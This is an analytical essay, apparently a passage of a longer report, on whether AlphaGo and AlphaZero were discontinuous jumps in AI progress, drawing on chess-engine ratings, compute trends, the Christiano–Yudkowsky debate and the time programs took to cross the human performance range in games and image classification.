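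AlphaZero was never on this list. DeepMind published some of its games and an outline of the code but did not release the program, so the SSDF could not test it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is also missing. The list's leader that year was a PC program called HIARCS 6.0. AI Impacts' finding therefore covers only programs that ordinary users could run, and does not show whether AlphaZero was a discontinuous jump. The best evidence on that question comes from AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish.

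### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Stockfish, a free program, had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. It scored each position with a handwritten formula that added up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Its *alpha-beta* search examined tens of millions of positions a second and skipped any line of play that one side would avoid because the search had already found it a better option. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions a second.

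*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero had won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drawn the rest. Many chess fans thought the match unfair. chess24 lists three complaints: Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had analysed, it ran on an unusual number of processor cores, and a fixed minute per move kept it from saving time for difficult positions. According to ChessBase, others complained that AlphaZero had run on a "supercomputer". One reader of the Princeton CITP post also objected to the lack of opening and endgame tables, and rated AlphaZero at 2,780, about 600 points below Stockfish.

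*AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reports that DeepMind played a longer match in early 2018 and changed most of the disputed conditions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the results in *Science* that December, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They gave Stockfish the same number of cores as in the championship. ChessBase adds that Stockfish also had endgame tables and 32 times as much memory for stored positions.

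| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB for stored positions | 44 cores, 32 GB for stored positions |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
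| Elo lead implied by the score | 100 | 52 |

These leads are small. The Stockfish version was about a year old, and progress on the Swedish list was about 54 points a year. If that version was roughly level with the list's leader, a 52-point lead puts AlphaZero almost exactly on trend, and a 100-point lead puts it a little under a year ahead of it.

A strictly equal hardware comparison is impossible because Stockfish could not use TPUs and AlphaZero depended on them. In the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues compare one of these TPUs to a Titan V, a high-end graphics card, so AlphaZero had the equivalent of roughly four such cards. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, so its win did not depend on a narrow hardware advantage. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with an opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. The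 book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White, but AlphaZero still won the match.

The lead may have halved partly because the second match was fairer. But slower games also tend to produce more draws, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess. AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner, and on those games alone the formula would give a lead of about 565 points, or more than ten years of progress. That figure cannot be compared with the Swedish trend line, whose ratings count draws, but it shows how one-sided a match with a 52-point gap can be.

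### Felten's straight line

In the Princeton CITP post, computer scientist Ed Felten based his case against an intelligence explosion on a graph much like the Swedish one. Computer speed and algorithms had improved exponentially, but chess ratings had risen linearly, by about 50 points a year. He concluded that exponential improvements in an AI system's inputs can produce slower growth in its performance.

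Felten told the readers who preferred an exponential scale that Elo was the more natural choice. Chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation's player classes each span 200 points. Another reader replied that chess results only establish which player is better, so any numerical scale of skill is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess", so the straightness of the line is rather weak evidence.

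Felten put AlphaZero at around 3,500, about 100 points above Stockfish, a gap equal to two years of progress at the usual rate. He also argued that chess ratings have a ceiling. A player that makes a mistake in 1% of positions will get through about half of its 50-move games without one. Against a perfect opponent, it should break even in those games and at worst lose all the others, so it scores at least 25%, which puts it within 200 points of perfect play. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at around 3,600, and he expected ratings to level off within a few years. A correspondence chess master replied in the comments that AlphaZero's results suggested programs were further from perfection than that.

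If the ceiling on chess ratings is anywhere near 3,600, chess was a poor place to look for a jump in 2017. The top rating on the Swedish list had been 3,366 a year earlier, so a program ten years ahead of trend would have needed a rating of about 3,960. Steady progress also doesn't rule out a later jump, since Go programs had improved fairly steadily for three decades before AlphaGo.

### Leela Chess Zero and NNUE

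In September 2021, Christiano asked Yudkowsky how he expected a graph of chess programs' strength to look, and whether neural networks would cause a noticeable jump. Yudkowsky expected the curve to rise a bit for Deep Blue, level off, and rise again for the Alpha series. He added that DeepMind had been aiming more for a simple and general program than for raw strength at chess. He said he had no strong view about the chess trend and did not remember anyone saying it had turned upwards. Christiano posted the Swedish list the next day and said he did not know what effect neural networks had had either. He thought the last rating came from the first Stockfish with a neural network, and he wanted to see one more rating after people had refined the networks.

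Later ratings fill that gap and cover two kinds of neural program. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is a free program that volunteers built by following AlphaZero's published method, and it runs on a graphics card. Stockfish added an "efficiently updatable neural network" (NNUE) in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes a network that does the job of the handwritten formula within the existing alpha-beta search. A typical chess move changes only part of the network's calculation, so the program updates that part and keeps the rest, making the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. The developers trained it on millions of positions that a search had already scored.

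NNUE came from computer shogi, so its success cannot be credited to AlphaZero alone. The two lines of development later merged when Stockfish 14's network was trained partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated.

The Stockfish project measured a gain of about 93 Elo points over 60,000 games in which each side had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the next full release, Stockfish 12, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11. On the Swedish SSDF list, the same upgrade gained 19 points, less than the margin of error. The ratings below come from *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), which rates all these Stockfish versions on the same type of processor.

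| Program | How it evaluates positions | SSDF rating, December 2022 | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9 | Handwritten formula | 3,474 | ±25 |
| Stockfish 10 | Handwritten formula | 3,510 | ±24 |
| Stockfish 11 | Handwritten formula | 3,535 | ±35 |
| Stockfish 12 | NNUE | 3,554 | ±28 |
| Stockfish 13 | NNUE | 3,574 | ±34 |
| Stockfish 14 | NNUE | 3,557 | ±38 |
| Stockfish 15 | NNUE | 3,574 | ±41 |
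| Lc0 0.28.2 | AlphaZero's method | 3,575 | ±26 |

Neural networks did not speed up rating gains on this list. Stockfish gained 61 points in the two years between versions 9 and 11, but only 39 in the slightly longer period between versions 11 and 15. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) shows Leela in first place with 3,591 points, but its lead was only 15 points and had shrunk to one by December. Felten's forecast of a plateau looks right here, although programs this strong may draw too often, when given hours to think, for the list to show which is stronger.

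Progress looks different in Stockfish's own fast tests. Stockfish 11, the last version before NNUE, was 150 points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero, a gain of about 50 points a year. Stockfish 12 added 130 points within eight months, putting it about two years ahead of that pace. More recently, Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points, Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18 gained 46 each, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained 44. These gains total at most 186 points in a little over four years, or about 42 a year. On this measure, neural evaluation produced one modest step, after which progress returned to roughly its old pace.

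Neural networks may also have kept Stockfish improving at its earlier pace. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes Stockfish's documentation, says the handwritten formula was about 250 points weaker than the network by August 2023, when the developers removed the formula. Without networks, Stockfish might have fallen well behind the old trend, unless the developers had used the time they spent on networks to find other improvements.

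AlphaZero's approach has not since gained a clear lead over the others. Chess Engines Diary (2025), a hobbyists' list, ranked Stockfish first in December 2025, with the top three programs about 30 points apart. The following month, Schröder wrote in *Diary STC rating list* that a new version of Stockfish was "closing in on Leela", which uses AlphaZero's approach and still led his list of fast games. The order at the top depends partly on which graphics card Leela runs on.

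### Why the jump was larger in Go

Before neural networks, people had written good formulas for judging chess positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book about game-playing programs, explains that nobody had found rules that worked for Go, so programs had to learn them from game records or self-play. AlphaZero's network was somewhat better than the formula it replaced in chess, whereas Go programs had mostly lacked a good way to judge positions until they used networks.

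Go also suits this kind of network better than chess does. In their 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues point out that Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend mainly on neighbouring points. In chess, pawns move differently on different rows, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

Shogi helps separate these explanations because it shares those awkward features of chess. In the same preprint, AlphaZero played 100 games against Elmo, the 2017 world computer shogi champion, and won 90, drew two and lost eight. That score implies a lead of about 400 Elo points, four times the lead over Stockfish in the first chess match. A poor fit between the game and the network therefore cannot be the main reason the chess lead was so small. More likely, the shogi lead was larger because shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions and had more room to improve.

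Draws also account for some of the difference. In games with a winner, AlphaZero did better in chess (28 wins to none) than in shogi (90 to eight). Christiano attributed the large jump in Go to very few people having invested in making Go programs better.

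## Computing power and investment

DeepMind had more computers and staff than any earlier developer of a Go program. The less of AlphaGo's lead those resources account for, the stronger the case for a leap in technique. If they account for most of it, the result is mainly evidence of what happens when a rich laboratory enters a neglected field.

### AlphaGo on different hardware

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, raised this question in the Future of Life Institute's article on AlphaGo, the day before the match against Lee Sedol began. He pointed to a part of DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper that press reports had mostly ignored. Silver and colleagues had run the same program on different numbers of ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), with two seconds of thinking time per move, and rated each version.

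| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

AlphaGo's ratings on different hardware span almost 1,000 points, although the networks and search method are the same. Brundage described this as the difference between amateur and professional skill. He noted that the version with one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the experimental Zen of January 2016. He could find no rival that used more than about 36 CPUs. The only one he knew to use GPUs was Facebook's darkfmcts3, which had up to 64 GPUs.

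Brundage's figures are right, but more than half of the rating gain came from adding a second GPU. A single GPU probably could not evaluate positions as fast as the search requested them. From two GPUs to 280, AlphaGo gained only 430 points, or about 60 for each doubling. With two GPUs, it was already about 800 points above Crazy Stone, roughly two-thirds of the largest version's lead. A small team could have afforded the two-GPU machine, so the huge cluster explains much less of the lead than the full range of ratings suggests.

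Training was a bigger obstacle for a small team. DeepMind trained the networks on 50 GPUs for about four weeks, using a large collection of human games. Its project also had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's had one or two. Brundage argued that estimates of how far AlphaGo departed from the trend should adjust for hardware, data and effort together.

He suggested that AI has several states of the art at any time, including the best result a small team can get on modest computers and the best result a dozen or more leading researchers can get on a very large cluster. Comparing Crazy Stone with AlphaGo mixes these two. The distinction seems sensible, but it makes the original question harder to answer. He knew of no earlier Go program with both a large team and a massive cluster, so there is no earlier trend in that category to compare AlphaGo with.

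Brundage also thought that if DeepMind had begun the project 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms on the hardware of that time might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap. Ten or 20 years earlier, they would probably not have produced a superhuman program. The size of the jump therefore depends partly on how much computing power is available when somebody first tries the method.

Brundage extended DeepMind's hardware curve to about five minutes of thinking per move, roughly what AlphaGo would have against Lee Sedol. This gave an Elo rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's. Brundage called the model naive and expected DeepMind to improve the program as well. DeepMind did, so the result in Seoul does not show whether hardware alone would have been enough.

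### Strength and compute in Hex

The AlphaGo ratings come from a single trained program. Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied the relationship more systematically by using AlphaZero's method to train many small programs with different amounts of compute. The programs played Hex, in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, small enough to compare the programs with perfect play.

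The curves had the same shape on every board. With very little training compute, a program played no better than at random. Beyond a certain amount its rating rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and it levelled off when play became perfect. On the rising part,

Elo gain ≈ 500 × log10(new training compute / old training compute).

A tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A doubling added about 150, enough to score about 70% against the weaker program. The compute needed grew by a steady factor with each step in board size, so Jones could use results on small boards to predict results on larger ones.

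He also found that training compute and run-time compute could replace each other. A program with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the run-time compute to play equally well. AlphaGo Zero likewise used heavy training and played on a single machine.

Hex is much simpler than Go, and nobody has shown that strength rises with compute at the same rate in both. If the rates were similar, a laboratory that increased its training compute tenfold every year would gain about 500 Elo points a year from compute alone, against roughly 200 on the old Go trend. DeepMind's programs gained about 2,000 points in the two years between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero. On these assumptions, extra compute would account for about half of that gain, and changes in network design could account for much of the rest. The Hex results make it plausible that strength rises smoothly with compute,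 and that a sudden gain in strength can come from a sudden increase in the compute a laboratory is willing to use.

### Was the compute itself off trend?

OpenAI reported that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems grew tenfold a year. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known by its original title "AI and Compute", estimated the training compute of prominent systems since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Where possible, OpenAI's staff counted the additions and multiplications that training required. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and a guess at the share of the chips' capacity used. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

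OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. Training AlexNet took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much, or about 1,700. That is a little over 18 doublings in five years, or one every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years. OpenAI attributed the faster growth mostly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

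The trend was visible before AlphaGo Zero, the last point on the chart. Google's translation system of September 2016 used about 79 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 13,600 times as much as AlexNet, which also works out to a doubling every three and a half months. Someone looking at the record-setting systems in late 2017 could reasonably have called AlphaGo Zero's compute normal for its date.

The trend did not last. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued soon afterwards that growth at this pace would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI had estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on all hardware. If computing power grew tenfold each year, the cost would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in a little over five years, unless chips became much cheaper.

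Growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs slowed well before any such limit. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) estimates the compute for AlphaStar, the program DeepMind built in 2019 to play the video game StarCraft II. It multiplies 12 agents by 44 days of training on 32 TPU boards each, and assumes that the boards did useful work a third of the time. The result is about the same as for AlphaGo Zero two years earlier, though the 2018 trend implied a figure more than a hundred times larger.

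AlphaGo Zero's use of compute looks much more unusual in light of later data than it did in 2017. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on over a hundred systems for the research group Epoch. They found that the compute used to train AI systems in general doubled about every six months after 2010. They also identified a separate group of very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled roughly every ten months. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are well above the trend line for that group.

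Removing the two AlphaGo outliers from the trend for large systems leaves the median slope unchanged but greatly reduces the scatter around it. The outliers matter more for estimates of how fast the frontier was moving, which use only systems that set a new record for compute. Removing them from that data greatly changes the upper end of the slope estimate, and a straight line fits the remaining points much better.

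How far ahead of trend AlphaGo Zero's compute was depends on the assumed doubling time. AlphaGo Zero used 22 times as much compute as Google's translation system, which came out 13 months earlier. That puts it about two months early if compute doubles every 3.4 months, a little over a year early if it doubles every six months, and between two and three years early if it doubles every ten. All of these leads are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's lead in playing strength, which was about ten years.

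AlphaGo could be a decade ahead in Go while being at most a few years ahead in computing power, partly because it was better designed and partly because earlier Go programs had missed most of the growth in computing power that other AI research had seen since 2012. DeepMind applied methods and budgets to Go that were becoming common elsewhere in AI.

### GPT-3's compute

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky asked how one would measure the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which many people felt was a difference in kind. Christiano replied that it was a lot of progress, but that "spending 100x more is a lot more money" (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky).

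A fair guess is that GPT-3 cost 100 times as much to train as GPT-2. Training a model of this sort takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, it trains on. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is the same amount. OpenAI did not publish a figure for GPT-2, but Epoch estimates a little over 20 petaflop/s-days, so compute rose by a factor of roughly 160. Cost probably rose by less because computing became somewhat cheaper between the two models.

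That increase took 15 months. Compute would have risen only about 21-fold in that time even at the rapid pace OpenAI estimated in 2018, and less than sixfold at Epoch's six-month doubling time. GPT-3 was a very large jump in resources over its own predecessor.

But GPT-2 had been a small project by the standards of the largest laboratories. How large the jump looks depends heavily on which earlier system is used for comparison, as the next table shows.

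| Compared with | Months before GPT-3 | Increase in compute | Ahead of a 6-month doubling trend | Ahead of a 10-month doubling trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15 | about 160 times | 2.4 years | 4.9 years |
| T5, Google's largest language model of 2019 | 7 | 9.5 times | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | 31 | about 2 times | 2 years behind | 1.7 years behind |

The comparison with T5 is the most useful one for language models, because T5 was the best-resourced language model before GPT-3. A lead of one to two years is noticeable, but a large competitor could close it by spending the money. AlphaGo Zero is an outlier, so the last row mostly confirms that GPT-3 did not use an unusually large amount of computation by the standards of AI as a whole. AlphaGo Zero had used the same amount, within a factor of about two, to learn Go two and a half years earlier.

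### The low-investment explanation

Christiano thinks jumps like AlphaGo's happen in fields where few people have invested. In his September exchanges with Yudkowsky, he said DeepMind could make so much progress in Go because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". A field where a single programmer holds the record still has many easy improvements left, and a large laboratory can make them all at once. When many well-funded teams compete, one of them makes each easy improvement as soon as it finds it, so the best system advances in smaller steps.

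In his published comments with Yudkowsky, Christiano distinguished two claims. One is that something is easier to improve when people have spent little on it, and the other is that people will spend enormous sums on every technology relevant to powerful AI before powerful AI arrives. An AlphaGo-like jump to powerful AI becomes unlikely only if both claims are true.

The theory allows some jumps. Christiano said that individual projects often make giant gains because they start with mistakes that are easy to fix, but the leading project has usually fixed such mistakes already. He would be surprised if research spending regularly produced something worth far more than it cost, but not if there were a tenfold return in a case picked because it had gone well.

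The evidence from board games modestly supports Christiano's theory, since AlphaZero's lead was small in chess, which had attracted far more effort than computer Go. But chess programs also had good rules for judging positions, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from investment. GPT-3 is a slightly better test, since large companies were already building language models when it appeared. It was a year or two ahead of their models in compute, which is about the lead one would expect under the theory when several rich firms had begun to compete.

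Yudkowsky accepted that DeepMind's spending might explain the sharp progress in Go. But he argued that important inventions often come from poorly funded parts of large fields, because the work most worth funding is not the work everyone is already competing on. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with total investment in transport at the time, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. Companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with access to a large company's chips was trying to build that kind of system.

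Yudkowsky put the disagreement in terms of what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, meaning things that could be known but that few people yet know. As he and Christiano set it out, Christiano's view requires that nobody can spend a billion dollars on compute for the crucial approach before someone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought this would be unusual for a major invention. He conceded that powerful AI might come from work in a crowded field, and even without any single large innovation, but he would not assume so in advance.

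Christiano replied that the money going into "better software" was no reason to expect slow progress in Go, because almost none of it went to Go. So for powerful AI to resemble AlphaGo, he argued, people would have to be neglecting the very abilities that make it powerful, such as automating AI research, not just investing in slightly the wrong areas. He thought this unlikely because the same technology would be useful for so much else.

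His other reply was that the Wright Flyer was an early version, which had to become much better before it mattered economically. As it improved, aviation turned from an invention into an industry. Christiano and colleagues record his view that large jumps become much rarer as technologies become more important and more people work on them. By 2021 he saw this happening in deep learning, where a new idea was increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size.

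Christiano treated the atomic bomb as the most extreme exception. He estimated that the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and that the Manhattan Project took only a couple of per cent of US munitions spending. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, agreed with Christiano about progress curves and noted that the country with the most to spend had made this exceptional jump. Still, a project that took so little of the budget fits Yudkowsky's description of a corner of a large field rather well.

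### Where a field ends

Christiano's theory predicts jumps in empty fields and smooth progress in crowded ones. A commenter in a forum discussion of the debate objected that these predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. In 1903, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. If a small group one day used a new technique to make a leap to very powerful AI, a defender of the theory could say that few people had been working on that technique, even though AI as a whole was crowded.

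Christiano answered that his claim was about how often big jumps happen. He accepted that some technologies come from an uncrowded area and suddenly overtake the best existing method on a task people care about a lot, but he thought they account for a small share of progress by any measure. He guessed that roughly 10% of progress in algorithms comes from big jumps and the rest from fairly smooth improvement.

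He also argued that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, nobody pays attention to it until it takes the lead, but in an important field people notice it earlier and begin to invest, so an observer can track the progress of both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples.

Another commenter objected that crude early cars attracted little money compared with horses, which left more room for rapid improvement once investment shifted to cars. A different commenter thought that a few inventions have most of the impact, so jumps can be rare and still determine what happens. Christiano acknowledged that a company may put about 20 person-years into a project before announcing it, in which case outsiders see a sudden jump. He believed such cases were becoming less common, but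 AlphaGo was very nearly one.

The boundary objection weakens the theory more as an explanation of past jumps than as a way to predict future ones. Forecasters can reduce the problem by defining a field in advance by the task people want done, whatever technique they use. By that definition, computer Go was a thinly funded field in 2014, which anyone could have checked at the time, and automated AI research would be a crowded one today. But the definition does not help predict a jump that comes from a technique nobody has thought of, and the dispute is about how likely such a technique is.

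### Jumps that come from spending

AI Impacts' method counts the full size of a jump even if it came from greater spending, while Christiano reduced his estimate of AlphaGo's jump to account for its hardware. Adjusting for hardware helps show whether AI techniques tend to improve in jumps, but the full figure is a better guide to whether AI progress could surprise the world.

A jump in spending is also easier to anticipate, because budgets have limits. After GPT-3, one forum commenter tried to estimate the worst case, a secret US government AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It would cost about a trillion dollars in present terms, 10,000 times as much as the largest known projects, which cost about $100 million. At OpenAI's 2018 pace, compute would grow by that factor in slightly under four years, so the commenter concluded that even this project would not be a large discontinuity.

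The conclusion depends on a trend that had already stopped holding. A 10,000-fold increase is about 13.3 doublings, which take 6.6 years at Epoch's general rate and 11 years at its rate for very large systems. At the slower rate, the secret project would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold if the previous record was recent. A sudden increase in spending stands out more when spending normally grows slowly.

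### Spending in 2026

In 2021 Christiano estimated that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and development and around $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected these sums to rise into the trillions before AI transformed the economy. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's position if research spending leapt from $100 billion in all of history to a trillion dollars in a single year.

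Spending has since grown very quickly, though without a leap of that size. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to raise capital spending by 77%, from about $410 billion the year before. These figures cover buildings and equipment of all kinds, so they are not directly comparable with Christiano's research estimates. Still, the trillion-dollar project in the forum commenter's worst case would now cost less than one and a half times what the four companies plan to spend in a year.

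An advantage in computing power as large as AlphaGo's therefore looks very unlikely to recur in the main areas of AI research. DeepMind used some 50 times as many CPUs as its rivals in Go, on top of its GPUs. Even a tenfold advantage over those four companies combined would now cost more than $7 trillion a year. A large laboratory could still come to dominate a specialised task that only a few academics have worked on.

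A jump could still happen if a company moved computers it already owns from other uses to training. OpenAI noted in 2018 that most neural-network computing went into running finished systems, so firms could switch much larger fleets of chips to training. If that is still broadly true, the largest training run could grow several-fold without any visible rise in spending.

A jump could also happen the way Brundage described in 2016, with a good method being discovered after plenty of hardware is already available. Heavy investment makes it less likely that such a method has gone unnoticed. But if one has, its discoverers could immediately try it with far more computing power than DeepMind had for AlphaGo, and the first result outsiders saw might already be far above the old trend.

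## How long programs took to pass the human range

How sudden a record looks also depends on how long programs had already been playing at a human level. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that Go programs took only two years to go from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Christiano expects AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. The history of Go fits both descriptions because the two men start counting at different levels of skill. Yudkowsky starts just below the weakest professionals, whereas counting from the level of human beginners gives more than 30 years.

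### From beginner to champion

In 2020 AI Impacts published a series of case studies on how long programs took to go from beginner level to the level of the best humans. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives about 49 years for chess. It puts a beginner at an Elo rating of 800 and the top of the human range at 2,882, the highest rating any person has reached. The period begins in 1957, when the first complete chess program probably played at about 800, and ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish rating list.

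Both dates are open to dispute. The first comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. The second date could be earlier, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. AI Impacts does not count that as superhuman, since winning one match does not prove a higher rating. But the Swedish ratings come from games between programs, so they are only roughly comparable with human ratings. Even counting from the later start date to 1997, chess programs took 40 years to cross the range.

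The programs then kept improving. AI Impacts' summary gives 11 years from superhuman play to the best level at the time of writing, but the body text gives at least 14. The longer figure fits the dates better, because the top rating on the Swedish list was still rising in 2020.

Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman, and kept improving for at least three more, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020). The first Go program dates from 1968, but Grace does not know how well it played. Programs seem to have been better than human beginners by 1987, though the early data are informed guesses by Fotland and Sensei's Library. A 30 kyu beginner is 35 ranks below the 6 dan that Zen reached in 2012, so at the old rate of about one rank a year, programs would have passed beginner level in roughly 1977. Going from beginner to superhuman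 may therefore have taken closer to 40 years than 30.

Grace dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. The later version was probably stronger than Ke Jie if the earlier one would have won at least 11% of its games against him. This is a cautious test, and DeepMind's ratings suggest that AlphaGo was already as strong as the best humans by March 2016.

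The next table adds AI Impacts' results for three other tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | about 20 |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 (trained person) | 3 |

The draughts figures are no more reliable than the early chess ones. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* bases its start date of 1956 partly on the fact that IBM's share price reportedly rose by fifteen points when the company showed Arthur Samuel's program to its shareholders. The end date is the year a program called Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. Draughts programs improved for another 13 years,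 until researchers worked out how either side can force a draw from the starting position.

The start date in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They thought a program could have beaten a new player as soon as the game came out in 1998. The end date is DeepMind's 5–0 win over MaNa, a professional who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. MaNa was a strong player but not a champion, and the match was played in StarCraft II, the sequel to the 1998 game. Korzekwa adds that the comparison with humans depends on how quickly the program is allowed to give commands.

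Programs took decades to pass the human range in all of the board games, and this would still be true if the start and end dates were off by several years. But a program could take 30 or 40 years in total and still make a sudden jump near the top of the range, so the totals do not show whether AlphaGo was a discontinuous jump.

### Amateurs, professionals and champions

Chess and Go have enough data to divide the passage through the human range into stages. In the table below, a strong amateur is 5 dan in Go, which Zen had reached by 2011, and is rated 2,200 in chess. AI Impacts quotes a scale on which 2,200 is professional level. At the Swedish list's usual pace of improvement, the best chess program would have reached 2,200 around 1994. "Far beyond" means 600 Elo points above the best human, which gives an expected score of 97% against that player.

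| Stage | Years in chess | Years in Go |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner to strong amateur | about 37 (1957–1994) | more than 24 (before 1987–2011) |
| Strong amateur to champion | about 12 (1994–2006) | about 5 (2011–2016) |
| Champion to far beyond | about 12 (2006–2018) | less than 1 (March 2016–January 2017) |

Programs in both games spent most of the time reaching strong amateur level. From there to the level of the best humans, Go programs advanced more than twice as fast as chess programs, and beyond it more than ten times as fast. The chess dates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as reaching champion level. If Deep Blue's win in 1997 counts, the stage from strong amateur to champion shrinks to about three years and the stage after it grows to 21.

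Go programs passed the professionals so quickly partly because professionals are close together in strength, as Christiano pointed out in the 2021 debate. On DeepMind's scale, Fan Hui was about 800 points below the best players. At the old rate of 200 points a year, programs would have taken about four years to cross that gap, but AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol in five months.

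The sensible level to start measuring from depends on how useful weaker programs are. If nobody has a use for a program until it matches a professional, its years at amateur level do little to prepare anyone. Amateur-level Go programs did have some use, since people bought them and practised against them.

In an online discussion of how to estimate such crossings, one participant was puzzled that Go seemed to imply an odd path for general AI. AI might first match an average person, and then years or decades later a new project would pass through the whole human range in a few months. A respondent proposed measuring people by how good they would become with extensive training, which makes the range much narrower. The respondent guessed that an ordinary person could reach a few amateur dan, and that about ten stones separate an unusually weak trained player from the best in the world.

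By the same rough guess, doubling the size of a network like AlphaZero's adds about one stone. Ten stones would then take ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. A laboratory that doubled its networks every year would cross the range in ten years, and one that made them ten times larger every year would cross it in three. The reply therefore attributed the speed of progress in Go mostly to a sudden increase in research effort, and said a similar increase was unlikely with general AI.

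### Tasks outside games

The quickest crossing in AI Impacts' studies was on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs get five guesses at what each picture shows. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) dates beginner-level performance to 2012, when AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, and trained human performance to 2015, when a newer network had an error rate of 4.5%.

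Three years is much shorter than the board games took, but the human range is also narrower. To set the beginner's level, AI Impacts had five people try the task. They got between 74% and 89% of the pictures right, with a median of 81%. The trained level is the 5.1% error rate of one person, the better of two who had learned the categories by practising on a few hundred images. Nobody has spent a lifetime competing at this task as people do at chess, so the top of the range is the level of a well-prepared volunteer. The crossing time also depends on the choice of beginner. AlexNet would have scored below the best of the five, so the crossing would have been even shorter with that person as the standard.

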